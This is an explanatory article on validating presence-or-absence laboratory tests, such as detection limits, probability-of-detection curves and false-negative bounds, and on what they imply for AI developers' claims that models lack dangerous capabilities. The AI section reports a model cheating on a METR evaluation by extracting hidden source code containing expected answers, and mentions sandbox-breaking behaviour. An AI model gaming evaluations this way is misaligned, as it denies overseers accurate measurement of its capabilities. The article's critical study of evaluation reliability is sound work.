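# Presence-or-absence test validation and claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

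## What does a negative result from a presence-or-absence test claim?

A presence-or-absence test gives one of two results, "detected" or "not detected". Chemists and microbiologists also call it a qualitative or binary test. Laboratories use such tests to look for *Salmonella* in food, banned drugs in an athlete's urine or petrol in fire debris, and they have methods for finding how often the tests are wrong. Developers of the most capable AI models now make similar claims. They test a model for an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and report that the model falls short of it. How far the laboratory methods apply to these claims depends first on what "not detected" means in the laboratory, where the question is simpler.

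### "Not detected in 25 g"

Suppose a food laboratory tests a one-tonne batch of cocoa powder for *Salmonella*. A technician mixes 25 g of the powder with a nutrient broth and keeps it warm so that any living cells multiply, a step called enrichment. The technician then looks for the bacterium by growing colonies or running a DNA test, and finds none. The laboratory reports "*Salmonella* not detected in 25 g".

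The weight of the sample is part of the result. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for validating microbiological methods (FDA, 2019) define a qualitative method as one that shows the presence or absence of the target "in a certain amount of sample", and they give 25 g as the unit of analysis for *Salmonella*. The laboratory tested one of the 40,000 portions of that size in the batch of cocoa.

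If a 1,000 kg batch of powder contains 1,000 living *Salmonella* cells scattered at random, a 25 g portion contains 0.025 cells on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.025), about 97.5%. Even a flawless test would therefore return "not detected" about 39 times out of 40. The FDA also describes a 375 g composite made up of fifteen 25 g units. The chance that the composite contains no cells is e^(−0.375), about 69%, so the batch would still pass more often than not. Cells in real powder tend to clump, which makes a single portion more likely to miss them all.

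The test can also miss cells that are in the portion. The FDA wants planners of a validation study to consider, among other things, stressed or injured cells and food ingredients that hinder growth. Analysts call the material they test the matrix, and a method that works well in one matrix, such as milk, may do badly in another, such as cocoa. Every method has a detection limit, an amount of the target below which it often fails to respond.

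A laboratory can report "not detected" when the batch is clean, when all the bacteria are in the 39,999 untested portions, or when the test misses bacteria in the tested portion. Reporting "absent" would mean claiming that the batch is clean, which no laboratory can establish from 25 g.

A negative result still sets a rough ceiling on the amount of the target. The ceiling depends on the size of the sample and how well the method works. At 200 cells per kilogram, a 25 g portion contains five cells on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. If the method reliably detects a single cell, "not detected" is then strong evidence against contamination that heavy.

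### The four outcomes

To find out how well a method works, a laboratory runs it on samples whose contents are already known. Say the laboratory prepares 100 portions with added *Salmonella* (spiked samples) and 100 that it knows are free of the bacteria. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Result of the test | *Salmonella* present | *Salmonella* absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Detected" | 94 (correct) | 2 (false positives) |
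| "Not detected" | 6 (false negatives) | 98 (correct) |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The false-negative rate, β, is the share of samples containing the target that the whole procedure reports as "not detected". Here it is 6 out of 100, or 6%. The false-positive rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%, so the true-negative rate, s, is 98%. Each error rate is calculated within a single column.

Someone deciding about a batch, however, wants to know how likely a "not detected" result is to be wrong. That figure comes from reading along the row, and it depends on how common the target is among the samples tested. If one in a hundred of 10,000 portions contains *Salmonella*, the test misses 6 of the 100 contaminated portions and correctly clears 9,702 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 6 of its 9,708 negatives are wrong, or 0.06%. If nine in ten portions contain it, β is still 6%, but the test misses 540 of 9,000 contaminated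 portions and correctly clears 980 of 1,000 clean ones, so more than a third of its negatives are wrong. Most food that reaches a laboratory is clean, so few negatives are wrong. A developer testing an AI model that it already suspects is near a danger threshold can't assume that the capability is similarly rare.

The two errors also have different consequences. The FDA tolerates a slightly higher false-positive rate in methods that only one laboratory has validated, because every sample will go through confirmatory testing. A false positive leads to a second test, but a false negative usually doesn't, so the cocoa goes on sale.

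Validating a method means showing, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements of a specific use. For regulatory purposes, for example, the FDA treats a method as valid only for the foods on which someone has tested it. The international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, covers validation along with staff competence, equipment, sample handling and the reporting of results. A laboratory that wants formal recognition under the standard applies to an accreditation body, which sends an assessor. The assessor examines records, watches the staff at work and judges whether the laboratory is competent and its methods valid for the tests it offers, but does not retest samples. According to *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*, a guide from Eurachem, a network of analytical chemists, the standard does not currently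 require laboratories to state an uncertainty with a qualitative result, though the guide offers ways to do so.

### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. The actor matters because the same laboratory advice may be worthless to someone without a laboratory but valuable to a trained team that lacks one piece of know-how.

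The result can depend on which test the evaluator chooses. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a 153-participant trial of physical laboratory work, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a sequence of steps. An evaluator who ran only the first study would have reported "detected", and one who ran only the second would have reported "not detected". Both could have been careful and still disagreed, because writing a protocol and doing the laboratory work are different capabilities, even if both evaluators used the same name for what they tested.

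CSIS notes that performance also varies with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the user. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget and further training to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation is somewhat like enrichment in the food laboratory. A technician who skipped the warm broth would find much less *Salmonella*, even though the cocoa was just as contaminated.

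A rule-out claim is a statement that a model lacks a named capability at or above a stated threshold. Developers attach consequences to these thresholds. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A finding that a model is below the threshold can therefore allow a developer to release it sooner or with weaker safeguards.

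### What recent rule-out claims rest on

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not claim that Astra, a model it had not yet released, fell below the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general instruction alone. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, based on strong preliminary scores and expert opinions. It did not assert that Astra had reached that level. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

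Further tests resolved the question within a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, reports that in expert-led assessments the model took control of a computer through a hardened browser and, separately, combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user administrator rights. OpenAI declared the threshold met and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Microbiologists would call this sequence a presumptive positive followed by a confirmation.

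The preceding model had received a negative result. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the testing report published with the model, OpenAI placed the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical. Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing it was unable to carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks. The evidence for the claim is a set of failed attempts, much as the evidence that cocoa is clean is a test portion in which nothing grew.

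Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons rely more on comparisons between models. The company has also made decisions because it could not rule out a capability. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help at an earlier threshold called ASL-3, so it deployed the model under the stricter safeguards for that level. Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 for help in making ones that already exist and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, it treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities because, it said, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. This comparison is reasonable, but it depends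 on the earlier finding, so if the tests of Mythos 5.1 missed something, the error carries over to Opus 5.5. Those tests were meant to show whether the model could let a well-resourced team replace what an outside review by MCNAIR called "extremely specialized expertise", which is hard to score automatically.

Anthropic has since repeated the finding for a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design had tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report so far has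 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The lack of a stated number is a serious gap, because nobody can count a test's false negatives without a rule for what counts as a positive. A food laboratory sets that rule before it opens the sample.

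OpenAI has the same gap as Anthropic. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which the model carried out weeks of simulated laboratory work with no further steering. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for what would count as concerning help. A test without a threshold can inform a judgement, but it cannot by itself give a result of "not detected".

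An evaluator can even reach a negative judgement when its test fails. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. For instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend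 in AI capabilities.

The conclusion may well be right, but it is a prediction based on background knowledge, as if the laboratory had dropped the sample and cleared the cocoa because the factory's earlier batches were clean. METR acknowledges this. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, and it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. An assessor under ISO/IEC 17025 would want METR to be much more independent of OpenAI.

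These claims are worded cautiously. Anthropic "treats" a model as lacking CB-2 capabilities, and METR "does not believe" that Sol would automate research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is blunter and describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It drew on an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR who contributed as individuals. The conference took place before any of the models above came out, and the tests have grown more elaborate since. However, the claims from 2026 show that developers and evaluators still rely on judgement as well as test results.

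Food laboratories also use judgement, but they can estimate how often their methods miss a target that is present. Can the methods used to make that estimate support a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability? If an assessor treated an AI evaluator as a testing laboratory, what false-negative rate could the assessor require, and could the evaluator show that it meets that requirement?

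## How do laboratories establish what a presence-or-absence test can detect?

A false-negative rate of 6% is hard to interpret without knowing how much *Salmonella* the technicians added to the samples. Almost any method would detect a million cells in a portion, but a good method might miss a large share of portions containing only one or two. Laboratories therefore test a method at several known amounts and plot how often it gives a positive result at each.

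### The probability-of-detection curve

Wehling, LaBudde and colleagues (2011) gave this plot its usual form in *Probability of detection (POD) as a statistical model for the validation of qualitative methods*. The horizontal axis shows the amount of the target in the sample, and the vertical axis shows the probability of a "detected" result. The height of the curve at zero is the false-positive rate. At any other amount, the distance from the curve up to 100% is the probability of a "not detected" result. The LOD50 and LOD95 are the amounts at which the curve reaches 50% and 95%.

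For bacteria, two assumptions are enough to give the shape of the curve, as Uhlig and Gowik (2017), in *Efficient estimation of the limit of detection*, explain. The first is that the organisms are scattered at random, with an average of d per test portion. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance that a portion holds exactly k organisms as e^(−d) d^k / k!. The second is that the method finds each organism with probability a, independently of the rest, and that finding one is enough for a "detected" result. A portion with k organisms then escapes detection with probability (1 − a)^k. Adding up over every possible k gives:

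P("not detected") = Σ e^(−d) d^k (1 − a)^k / k! = e^(−d) × e^(d(1 − a)) = e^(−ad)

POD = 1 − e^(−ad)

Setting POD to 0.5 gives LOD50 = ln 2 / a, or about 0.69/a. Setting it to 0.95 gives LOD95 = ln 20 / a, or about 3.0/a. A perfect method (a = 1) therefore needs an average of three organisms per portion to respond 95% of the time, and a method that finds only half the organisms needs six. Because a is the model's only parameter, the LOD95 is always about 4.3 times the LOD50.

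When portions contain an average of one organism each, e^(−1), or 37%, of them contain none, so even a perfect method correctly returns "not detected" for those portions. The *DLWG Executive Summary* (2006) was written by a working group on detection limits for AOAC INTERNATIONAL, an association that publishes official methods of analysis. The group calculates that, because some portions are empty, no method can have an LOD50 below about 0.028 organisms per gram with a 25 g portion, allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate. A clearly higher LOD50 means that the method is also missing organisms in portions that contain them.

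The table compares a perfect method with one that finds each organism half of the time.

| Average organisms per portion | Portions holding none | "Detected", a = 1 | "Detected", a = 0.5 | Contaminated portions missed, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 5% | 49% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

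At one organism per portion, the weaker method returns "not detected" for about 61 portions in 100. Of these, 37 are empty and 24 contain bacteria that the method missed. The last column shows the false-negative rate, β, which falls from 49% to under 1% as the amount of bacteria increases, even though the method stays the same. A false-negative rate for this method should therefore be reported with the amount of bacteria it applies to.

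Real data don't always fit the model. Uhlig and Gowik note that the estimate of *a* is sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a probability. They take this as a sign that the samples held more bacteria than the technicians intended, or that the method gave too many false positives.

### Detection limits in chemistry

Chemists rarely have to worry that a portion will contain none of the target, because a food with even a trace of gluten has billions of gluten molecules in every spoonful. They do have to deal with noise, because an instrument gives a slightly different reading each time, even on a blank (a sample with none of the target in it). The chemist Lloyd Currie worked out the consequences of this noise in *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968).

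Suppose that readings on blanks average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the noise is the same at every amount. The chemist has to choose a reading above which to report "detected". A reasonable choice is 1.645σ, which blanks exceed only 5% of the time. Currie called this the decision limit. If a sample's true amount produces an average reading of exactly 1.645σ, half of its readings fall below the limit and the method misses it 50% of the time. EFLM, the European federation for laboratory medicine, stresses this miss rate in its teaching slides. To reduce misses to 5%, the true amount has to be large enough to raise the average reading by another 1.645σ, to 3.29σ. Currie called this the detection limit.

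Both limits can be plotted on a POD curve, which starts at 5% for a blank and reaches 50% at the decision limit and 95% at the detection limit. The LOD95 is therefore twice the LOD50, compared with 4.3 times for randomly scattered bacteria. If the noise grows with the amount, as it often does, the detection limit is higher than 3.29σ.

The names for these limits vary, which can mislead readers. The FDA's glossary describes a detection limit as the lowest level that is statistically different from a blank, and has a separate entry, "minimum detectable concentration", for the amount the method will detect with high probability, usually above 95%. *Capability of detection* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization, calls this second quantity the "minimum detectable value". A laboratory that advertised its decision limit as its detection limit would miss half the samples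 at the advertised amount.

### The steps of a validation study

The third edition of the FDA's guidelines describes how a laboratory validates a new method for a common food pathogen. The laboratory that developed the method first tests it without food, on pure cultures of 50 strains of the target organism, or 100 serotypes (varieties that differ in their surface molecules) for *Salmonella*. The strains should reflect the organism's genetic and biochemical diversity, and how dangerous and common each strain is. Microbiologists call this set of strains the inclusivity panel.

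The laboratory runs the panel at 10 to 100 times the method's LOD50. By the POD formula, a working method tested at ten times its LOD50 misses a strain by chance only once in 1,024 tests (2^−10). A miss at that concentration therefore probably means that the method can't recognise the strain.

The laboratory also tests 30 strains of other organisms, mostly close relatives of the target that might cause a false positive. Technicians grow these to their maximum density, about a billion cells per millilitre. If the method gives negative results at that density, these organisms are unlikely to cause false positives in food.

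Next, the technicians prepare portions of food at three levels of contamination. They add no bacteria to the first group, enough to the second for between 25% and 75% of the portions to test positive, and about ten times that amount to the third. Microbiologists call the second, partly positive level "fractional". The developing laboratory tests 20 portions at that level and five at each of the others. All five portions at the high level must test positive. A positive result in a portion with no added bacteria suggests a laboratory error and can disqualify the data.

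The technicians also try to make the samples resemble contaminated food from a shop or factory. They refrigerate perishable food for 48 to 72 hours after spiking it, and keep frozen or shelf-stable food for at least two weeks, so that the bacteria have to survive storage. In one food they add a competing organism that reacts similarly, at ten times the level of the target. Where the FDA has an established culture method for the pathogen, they run it for comparison.

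Before a method can be used for all regulatory work, at least ten laboratories must each return usable data on eight portions at each of three levels, for a total of at least 240 portions for one food. The FDA suggests inviting four extra laboratories, because unforeseen problems can spoil a data set.

The FDA relaxes its requirements for viruses and parasites that are hard to grow, accepting a minimum of five laboratories and negotiating the number of strains. In an outbreak, testing by one laboratory can be enough, without ageing the samples or adding competing microbes. Laboratories may not use such an emergency method for routine surveys, and it must be fully validated if there is a lasting need for it.

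Establishing what a test can detect depends on knowing how many bacteria went into the food. Technicians usually estimate the number by diluting a culture until only some of the tubes show growth, and with three tubes per dilution the estimate is rough. AOAC's working group noted a newer option, a cell-sorting machine that dispenses precise numbers of cells.

AOAC's own guideline, *Appendix J* (2011), covers POD, LOD50 and fractional recovery and uses study designs in line with the FDA's. In 2024 AOAC reported that it was examining a proposal to revise the guideline because pathogens, foods and detection technology had changed. According to minutes from the International Association for Food Protection's *Applied Laboratory Methods PDG* (2026), an AOAC representative told a meeting on July 26, 2026 that 96 volunteers were still working on this in three groups.

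### Why the partly positive level matters

The FDA's design tests 20 of the developing laboratory's 30 portions at the level where a good method is expected to fail about half the time, because results at the other levels provide little information about how sensitive the method is.

One of the two methods in the table finds every organism, and the other finds half of them. Both will probably score 20 out of 20 at an average of ten organisms per portion, and 0 out of 20 at 0.01 per portion. At one per portion, the better method should score about 13 and the weaker one about 8, so the study has some chance of telling them apart. A portion at the LOD50 provides about ten times as much information about the parameter a as a portion at ten times the LOD50, as measured by Fisher information, a standard statistical measure.

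AOAC's group knew that the top of the curve is of particular interest because hardly any portions are empty near 100%, so a shortfall there consists mainly of false negatives. However, the curve approaches 100% so gradually that this part is hard to measure precisely in a study. The group therefore recommends working around 50%, where the curve is steep.

The laboratory then has to infer the LOD95 from the LOD50, and the inference is only as reliable as the model. Suppose an ingredient is unevenly mixed through a food and completely blocks the test in 10% of portions. At the level where the method would otherwise detect half of the portions, it now detects 45%, a difference too small to notice with 20 portions. But the method can't detect more than 90% of portions at any level, so it has no LOD95. The five high-level portions offer some protection, but all five would still come up positive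 about 59% of the time (0.9^5), and the method would then pass this part of the study.

### A worked example

AOAC's *Proposed Use of a 50 % Limit of Detection Value* (2005), prepared under contract to the FDA, shows how to calculate an LOD50 using data from a small hypothetical study.

| Organisms added per 25 g | Portions tested | "Detected" | "Not detected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
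| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

AOAC uses the Spearman–Kärber method, which biologists also use to work out the dose that kills half of a group of animals. It averages over the levels on a logarithmic scale. Zero has no logarithm, so AOAC enters 0.1 for the portions with nothing added, and the four levels become −1, 0, 1 and 2. The share of positives rises by 0.5 over the first interval, whose midpoint is −0.5. It rises by 0.4 over the second (midpoint 0.5) and by 0.1 over the third (midpoint 1.5). Multiplying each rise by its midpoint and adding the results gives:

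(0.5 × −0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1.5) = 0.10

The LOD50 is 10^0.10, or 1.26 organisms per 25 g.

AOAC gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 3.03. Each level adds p(1 − p)/(n − 1) to the variance, where p is the share of positives and n the number of portions. This is 0.25/9 at one organism, 0.09/9 at ten, and zero at the other two levels, where every portion gave the same result. The total is 0.038, so the standard error is 0.19, and the interval extends by a factor of about 2.4 in each direction.

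A perfect method would have an LOD50 of 0.69, which is inside this interval, so after 40 portions the laboratory can't show that its method misses any organisms. It also can't rule out an LOD50 more than four times the ideal.

If the LOD50 is 1.26, then a is 0.55, and the method should miss a portion at the ten-organism level about once in 250 tries. The chance of at least one miss in ten portions is only about 4%, so a real laboratory would want to know whether the one negative at that level was bad luck or whether something in that portion had blocked the test.

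Two other figures in the document appear to be mistakes. AOAC puts the lowest theoretically possible LOD50 at 0.307 organisms per portion, but the Poisson formula gives 0.69, which agrees with the working group's later summary. AOAC also derives an LOD90 of 2.87 from the example, but the formula gives 4.2.

Testing more portions narrows the interval. In another of AOAC's scenarios, ten laboratories test 190 portions in total, and 39 of the 90 portions at one level test positive. The LOD50 is 0.70, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.875.

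### Comparison with a reference method

Most validation studies also compare the new method with a reference method, usually a slow but trusted culture technique. The simplest comparison is the difference in POD (dPOD), which is the new method's share of positives minus the reference method's at the same level. If the new method finds 9 of 20 portions positive and the reference method finds 11 of 20, the dPOD is −0.10. The dPOD depends heavily on the level. The two methods in the first table differ by 24 percentage points at one organism per portion, but by less than one point at ten organisms per portion.

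The relative level of detection (RLOD) doesn't have this weakness. It is the LOD50 of the new method divided by the LOD50 of the reference method, so a value above 1 means that the new method is less sensitive. Under the POD formula, the amount of bacteria cancels out:

RLOD = ln(1 − POD of reference method) / ln(1 − POD of new method)

For 11 and 9 positives out of 20, this gives ln(0.45)/ln(0.55), or about 1.3. The laboratory doesn't need to know how many organisms the portions contained, only that both methods were tested at the same contamination level. This is very useful in practice, because bacteria are hard to count when there is less than one per portion on average. The RLOD is the FDA's preferred statistic for comparing methods.

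It is also part of ISO 16140-2, the international standard for validating a commercial method against a reference method. According to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, the laboratory tests 20 portions at a low level and compares the RLOD with a preset acceptability limit. The standard itself, ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2016), bases such limits on expert opinion and earlier validation studies, not a statistical test. The 2003 edition used a chi-squared test, which in practice missed differences that many microbiologists thought important. An amendment, ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2024), revised how laboratories evaluate the comparison data and calculate the RLOD between laboratories.

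A comparison is easiest to interpret when both methods start from the same enriched portion. If the reference method then finds *Salmonella* and the new method doesn't, the new method has missed it. ISO calls this a paired study and requires it wherever the two methods share their first step. Methods that need different broths have to use separate portions, and at low levels one portion may contain bacteria while another contains none. If two perfect methods test separate portions and half of all portions are contaminated, the new method has a 50% chance of getting an empty portion whenever the reference method finds the target. Counting every disagreement as an error would then give a perfect method a false-negative rate of 50%. AOAC's *BPMM Task Force Final Report* (2006) lists this high rate of apparent false negatives among the faults that critics had found in its older guidelines.

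The reference method can also miss bacteria that the new method finds, which makes correct detections look like false positives. AOAC's group suggests retesting the disputed samples with both methods, or using a third method that works on a different principle. It also proposes "dilution to extinction", which needs no separate reference test. Technicians mix contaminated food into clean food in smaller and smaller proportions until the new method detects bacteria in only some of the portions, and finally in none. They confirm the results on the same enriched samples and calculate the LOD50 directly.

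### Variation between laboratories

The same method can have different detection limits in different laboratories. One reason is that culture media vary between manufacturers and even between lots from the same manufacturer. AOAC's *Appendix I* (2005) states that this variation "cannot be controlled" and recommends that laboratories check a new manufacturer's medium against the one used in the validation study.

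Uhlig and Gowik extend the POD formula to measure such differences. They give each laboratory its own value of a and assume that the logarithm of a is normally distributed across laboratories. They also vary five conditions within each laboratory: the technician, the culture medium, the thawing process, the incubator and the background bacteria. Two options for each condition give 32 combinations, but a balanced selection of eight is enough to estimate each condition's effect.

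In Uhlig and Gowik's worked example, five laboratories test 32 portions each at 0.8 organisms per millilitre. One laboratory detects the target in 69% of its portions and another in only 25%. Results also vary with conditions within a laboratory. A third laboratory, which detects the target in 59% of its portions overall, finds it in all four portions under two combinations of conditions and in none under another. The average a is 0.61, which gives a seemingly good LOD50 of 1.13 organisms per millilitre, but 95% of LOD50s should fall between about 0.25 and 5, a twentyfold range. They think this range may be wide enough to question whether the method is fit for use.

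Uneven or unstable samples could explain part of the spread. To check, Uhlig and Gowik run a reference method on the same material. Its LOD50 is 0.88, so the ratio of the two methods' detection limits (RLOD) is 1.28. They report that the RLOD varies considerably less than the new method's own detection limit, with a standard deviation of 0.49 compared with 0.76. However, the 0.49 was calculated with base-10 logarithms and the 0.76 with natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, 0.49 becomes about 1.1, so the example doesn't show that the RLOD varies less. Each RLOD in that calculation is based on only four portions per method, so chance alone would make them vary widely.

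*Validation of R5 dip-stick RIDA QUICK Gliadin* (2017), an 18-laboratory study of a dipstick test for gluten, followed AOAC's guideline for yes-or-no chemical methods. The guideline covered how much the probability of detection (POD) varies between laboratories at a given concentration, but not how much the detectable concentration itself varies, which is what someone serving a customer with coeliac disease needs to know. The researchers therefore had to use a newer statistical approach. ISO's technical specification *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (ISO/TS 27878, 2023) now offers methods for estimating variation in the detectable level. It covers continuous quantities, such as the content of a chemical, and countable ones, such as copies of a virus's RNA.

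An earlier proposal, *A protocol for the validation of qualitative methods of detection* (2012), more directly gives the probability of a positive result, with an interval that should contain the probabilities for 95% of the laboratories using the method. This is more useful than an average to a customer choosing a laboratory, because their sample will go to one laboratory, which may be one of the worse ones.

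### Variation between foods

Besides hindering growth, a food can block the reaction that copies DNA in a PCR test. AOAC's group strongly recommends that every DNA-based test include an internal control, a piece of DNA that the test should always copy. If the control isn't copied, something in the food has blocked the reaction, and the laboratory knows it can't trust a negative result.

No laboratory can validate a method on every food. *Microbiological Detection Methods Assuring the Right Fit* (2019) notes that AOAC recognises more than 100 subcategories of food but requires tests on only 15 foods for its broadest level of validation. The FDA sorts foods into nine categories and treats a new food according to how closely it resembles one the laboratory has already tested. A food from a different category needs a new validation study. If the food is from the same category, the laboratory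 spikes a portion with 30 or fewer cells of the target microbe and tests it alongside the real sample. If the spiked portion tests negative, the laboratory must disregard the real sample's result and use the conventional culture method. After seven positive spiked portions in a row, or 19 out of 20, the laboratory can stop spiking that food, although seven successes are still compatible with a miss rate of about a third.

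ADRIA's *Summary Report for the ISO 16140-2 validation of Salmofast PCR method* (2026) describes how a PCR test for *Salmonella* was validated on 390 samples from five food categories and one category of factory-environment samples. ADRIA, a French laboratory, preferred naturally contaminated samples but had trouble finding them. Only six of the 96 samples it tested without adding bacteria contained *Salmonella*. The other 195 positives came from samples that its technicians had contaminated themselves, mostly with five cells or fewer, after weakening the bacteria by heating, chilling, freezing or drying them.

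The test did badly on two materials, factory dust and raw poultry. ADRIA tried it on 12 dust samples, ten of them positive. Something in the dust interfered with the reaction in a third of the samples, and the test gave two false negatives. On raw poultry, it missed *Salmonella* in five samples where the reference method found it. The manufacturer says the antibiotic in the enrichment broth, meant to suppress other bacteria, doesn't suppress the ones that live on poultry, so *Salmonella* can't multiply enough for the test to detect it.

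ADRIA and the manufacturer removed dust from the method's scope, partly because they saw little demand for testing it. Poultry was also removed. The report's title states both exclusions, but raw poultry is one of the foods people most often test for *Salmonella*. A laboratory that used Salmofast on raw chicken and reported "not detected" would have no validation to support the result.

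## How is a false-negative rate measured, and what rates do regulators accept?

The invented laboratory in the cocoa example missed 6 of the 100 samples known to contain *Salmonella*. Many validation studies record no misses, and the FDA's design requires a method to detect all five portions at its high level. A method that detects five out of five could still miss some samples in later use, so a laboratory has to work out how high the true miss rate could be.

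### The bound after zero misses

Suppose a method misses a share β of positive samples, and each sample is independent of the others. The method detects one sample with probability 1 − β, and all n of them with probability (1 − β)^n. At β = 20%, ten detections in a row would happen about 11% of the time, so ten out of ten doesn't rule out a miss rate of 20%. At β = 30% it would happen less than 3% of the time, which makes 30% hard to believe. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an unbroken run has exactly a 5% chance:

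(1 − β)^n = 0.05, so β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten samples without a miss give a bound of 26%, and five give 45%. When β is small, ln(1 − β) is close to −β, so the bound is roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

If an assessor passes only methods whose 95% confidence bound is 5% or lower, a method that really misses more than 5% of samples will pass less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a particular method that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on how good such methods usually are.

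If the test misses a known positive, the laboratory can continue the study, but it needs more known positives to support the same claim. The table shows how many are needed at 95% confidence.

| Miss rate to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

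If a laboratory tests 59 samples and misses one, the upper bound on the miss rate is 7.8%. With two misses, it is about 10%. The laboratory can't add 34 samples after the first miss and claim the 5% rate from the "one miss" column, because that gives the method two chances to pass. A method with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this two-step plan about 7.5% of the time. The laboratory should fix the number of samples and the number of misses it will tolerate before it starts.

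Requiring zero misses often fails good methods. A method that misses only 1% of samples, one-fifth of a 5% limit, has just a 55% chance of testing 59 samples without a miss. If the plan instead uses 124 samples, 65 more, and allows up to two misses, the same method passes 87% of the time, and the assessor has the same protection against bad methods.

### What the samples have to represent

The calculation gives the same result for 59 portions from one carton of milk as for portions of 59 different foods, although the two studies support very different claims. Suppose a laboratory tests six portions of each of ten foods, chosen at random, and misses none. If misses happen mainly because some foods block the test completely, the laboratory has only ten independent samples, not 60, and can conclude only that at most 26% of foods block the test.

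According to Eurachem/CITAC's *Bewertung der Leistung und Unsicherheit in der qualitativen chemischen Analyse* (2021), the German edition of the Eurachem guide mentioned earlier, an analyst who finds no false positives in 59 experiments may conclude that the false-positive rate is no greater than 5%, provided the experiments cover the likely range of materials. The guide also warns against borrowing error rates from the literature. A published study may have used samples far above the detection limit, in materials that interfere little with the test, which would make the method look better than it is on a laboratory's harder samples.

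A test's measured miss rate partly reflects the skill of the people running it. In feed microscopy, a technician identifies bone fragments or toxic seeds by eye. van Raamsdonk, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assurance and control of methods to examine visually recognisable substances*, therefore want laboratories to assess the written protocol and the technician's expertise separately. A trainee following the same protocol as an expert may not match the expert's low miss rate.

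Many laboratories run a quick screening test and then confirm only the positives, so a target missed at either stage goes unreported. A 5% miss rate at screening and a 2% miss rate at confirmation give the whole procedure a miss rate of 6.9% (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). According to the guide, laboratories should evaluate the error rates of the whole procedure and check that the screening stage misses few enough targets.

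### When experiments become impractical

The guide has its own version of the "no misses" column, which covers false positives as well as false negatives. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one false result, it gives 59 tests if the true rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and 598 if it is 0.5%. For a 99% chance, the numbers are 90, 459 and 919. Some published error rates are 0.5% or lower, so a laboratory with a good method might run hundreds of tests without seeing a false result.

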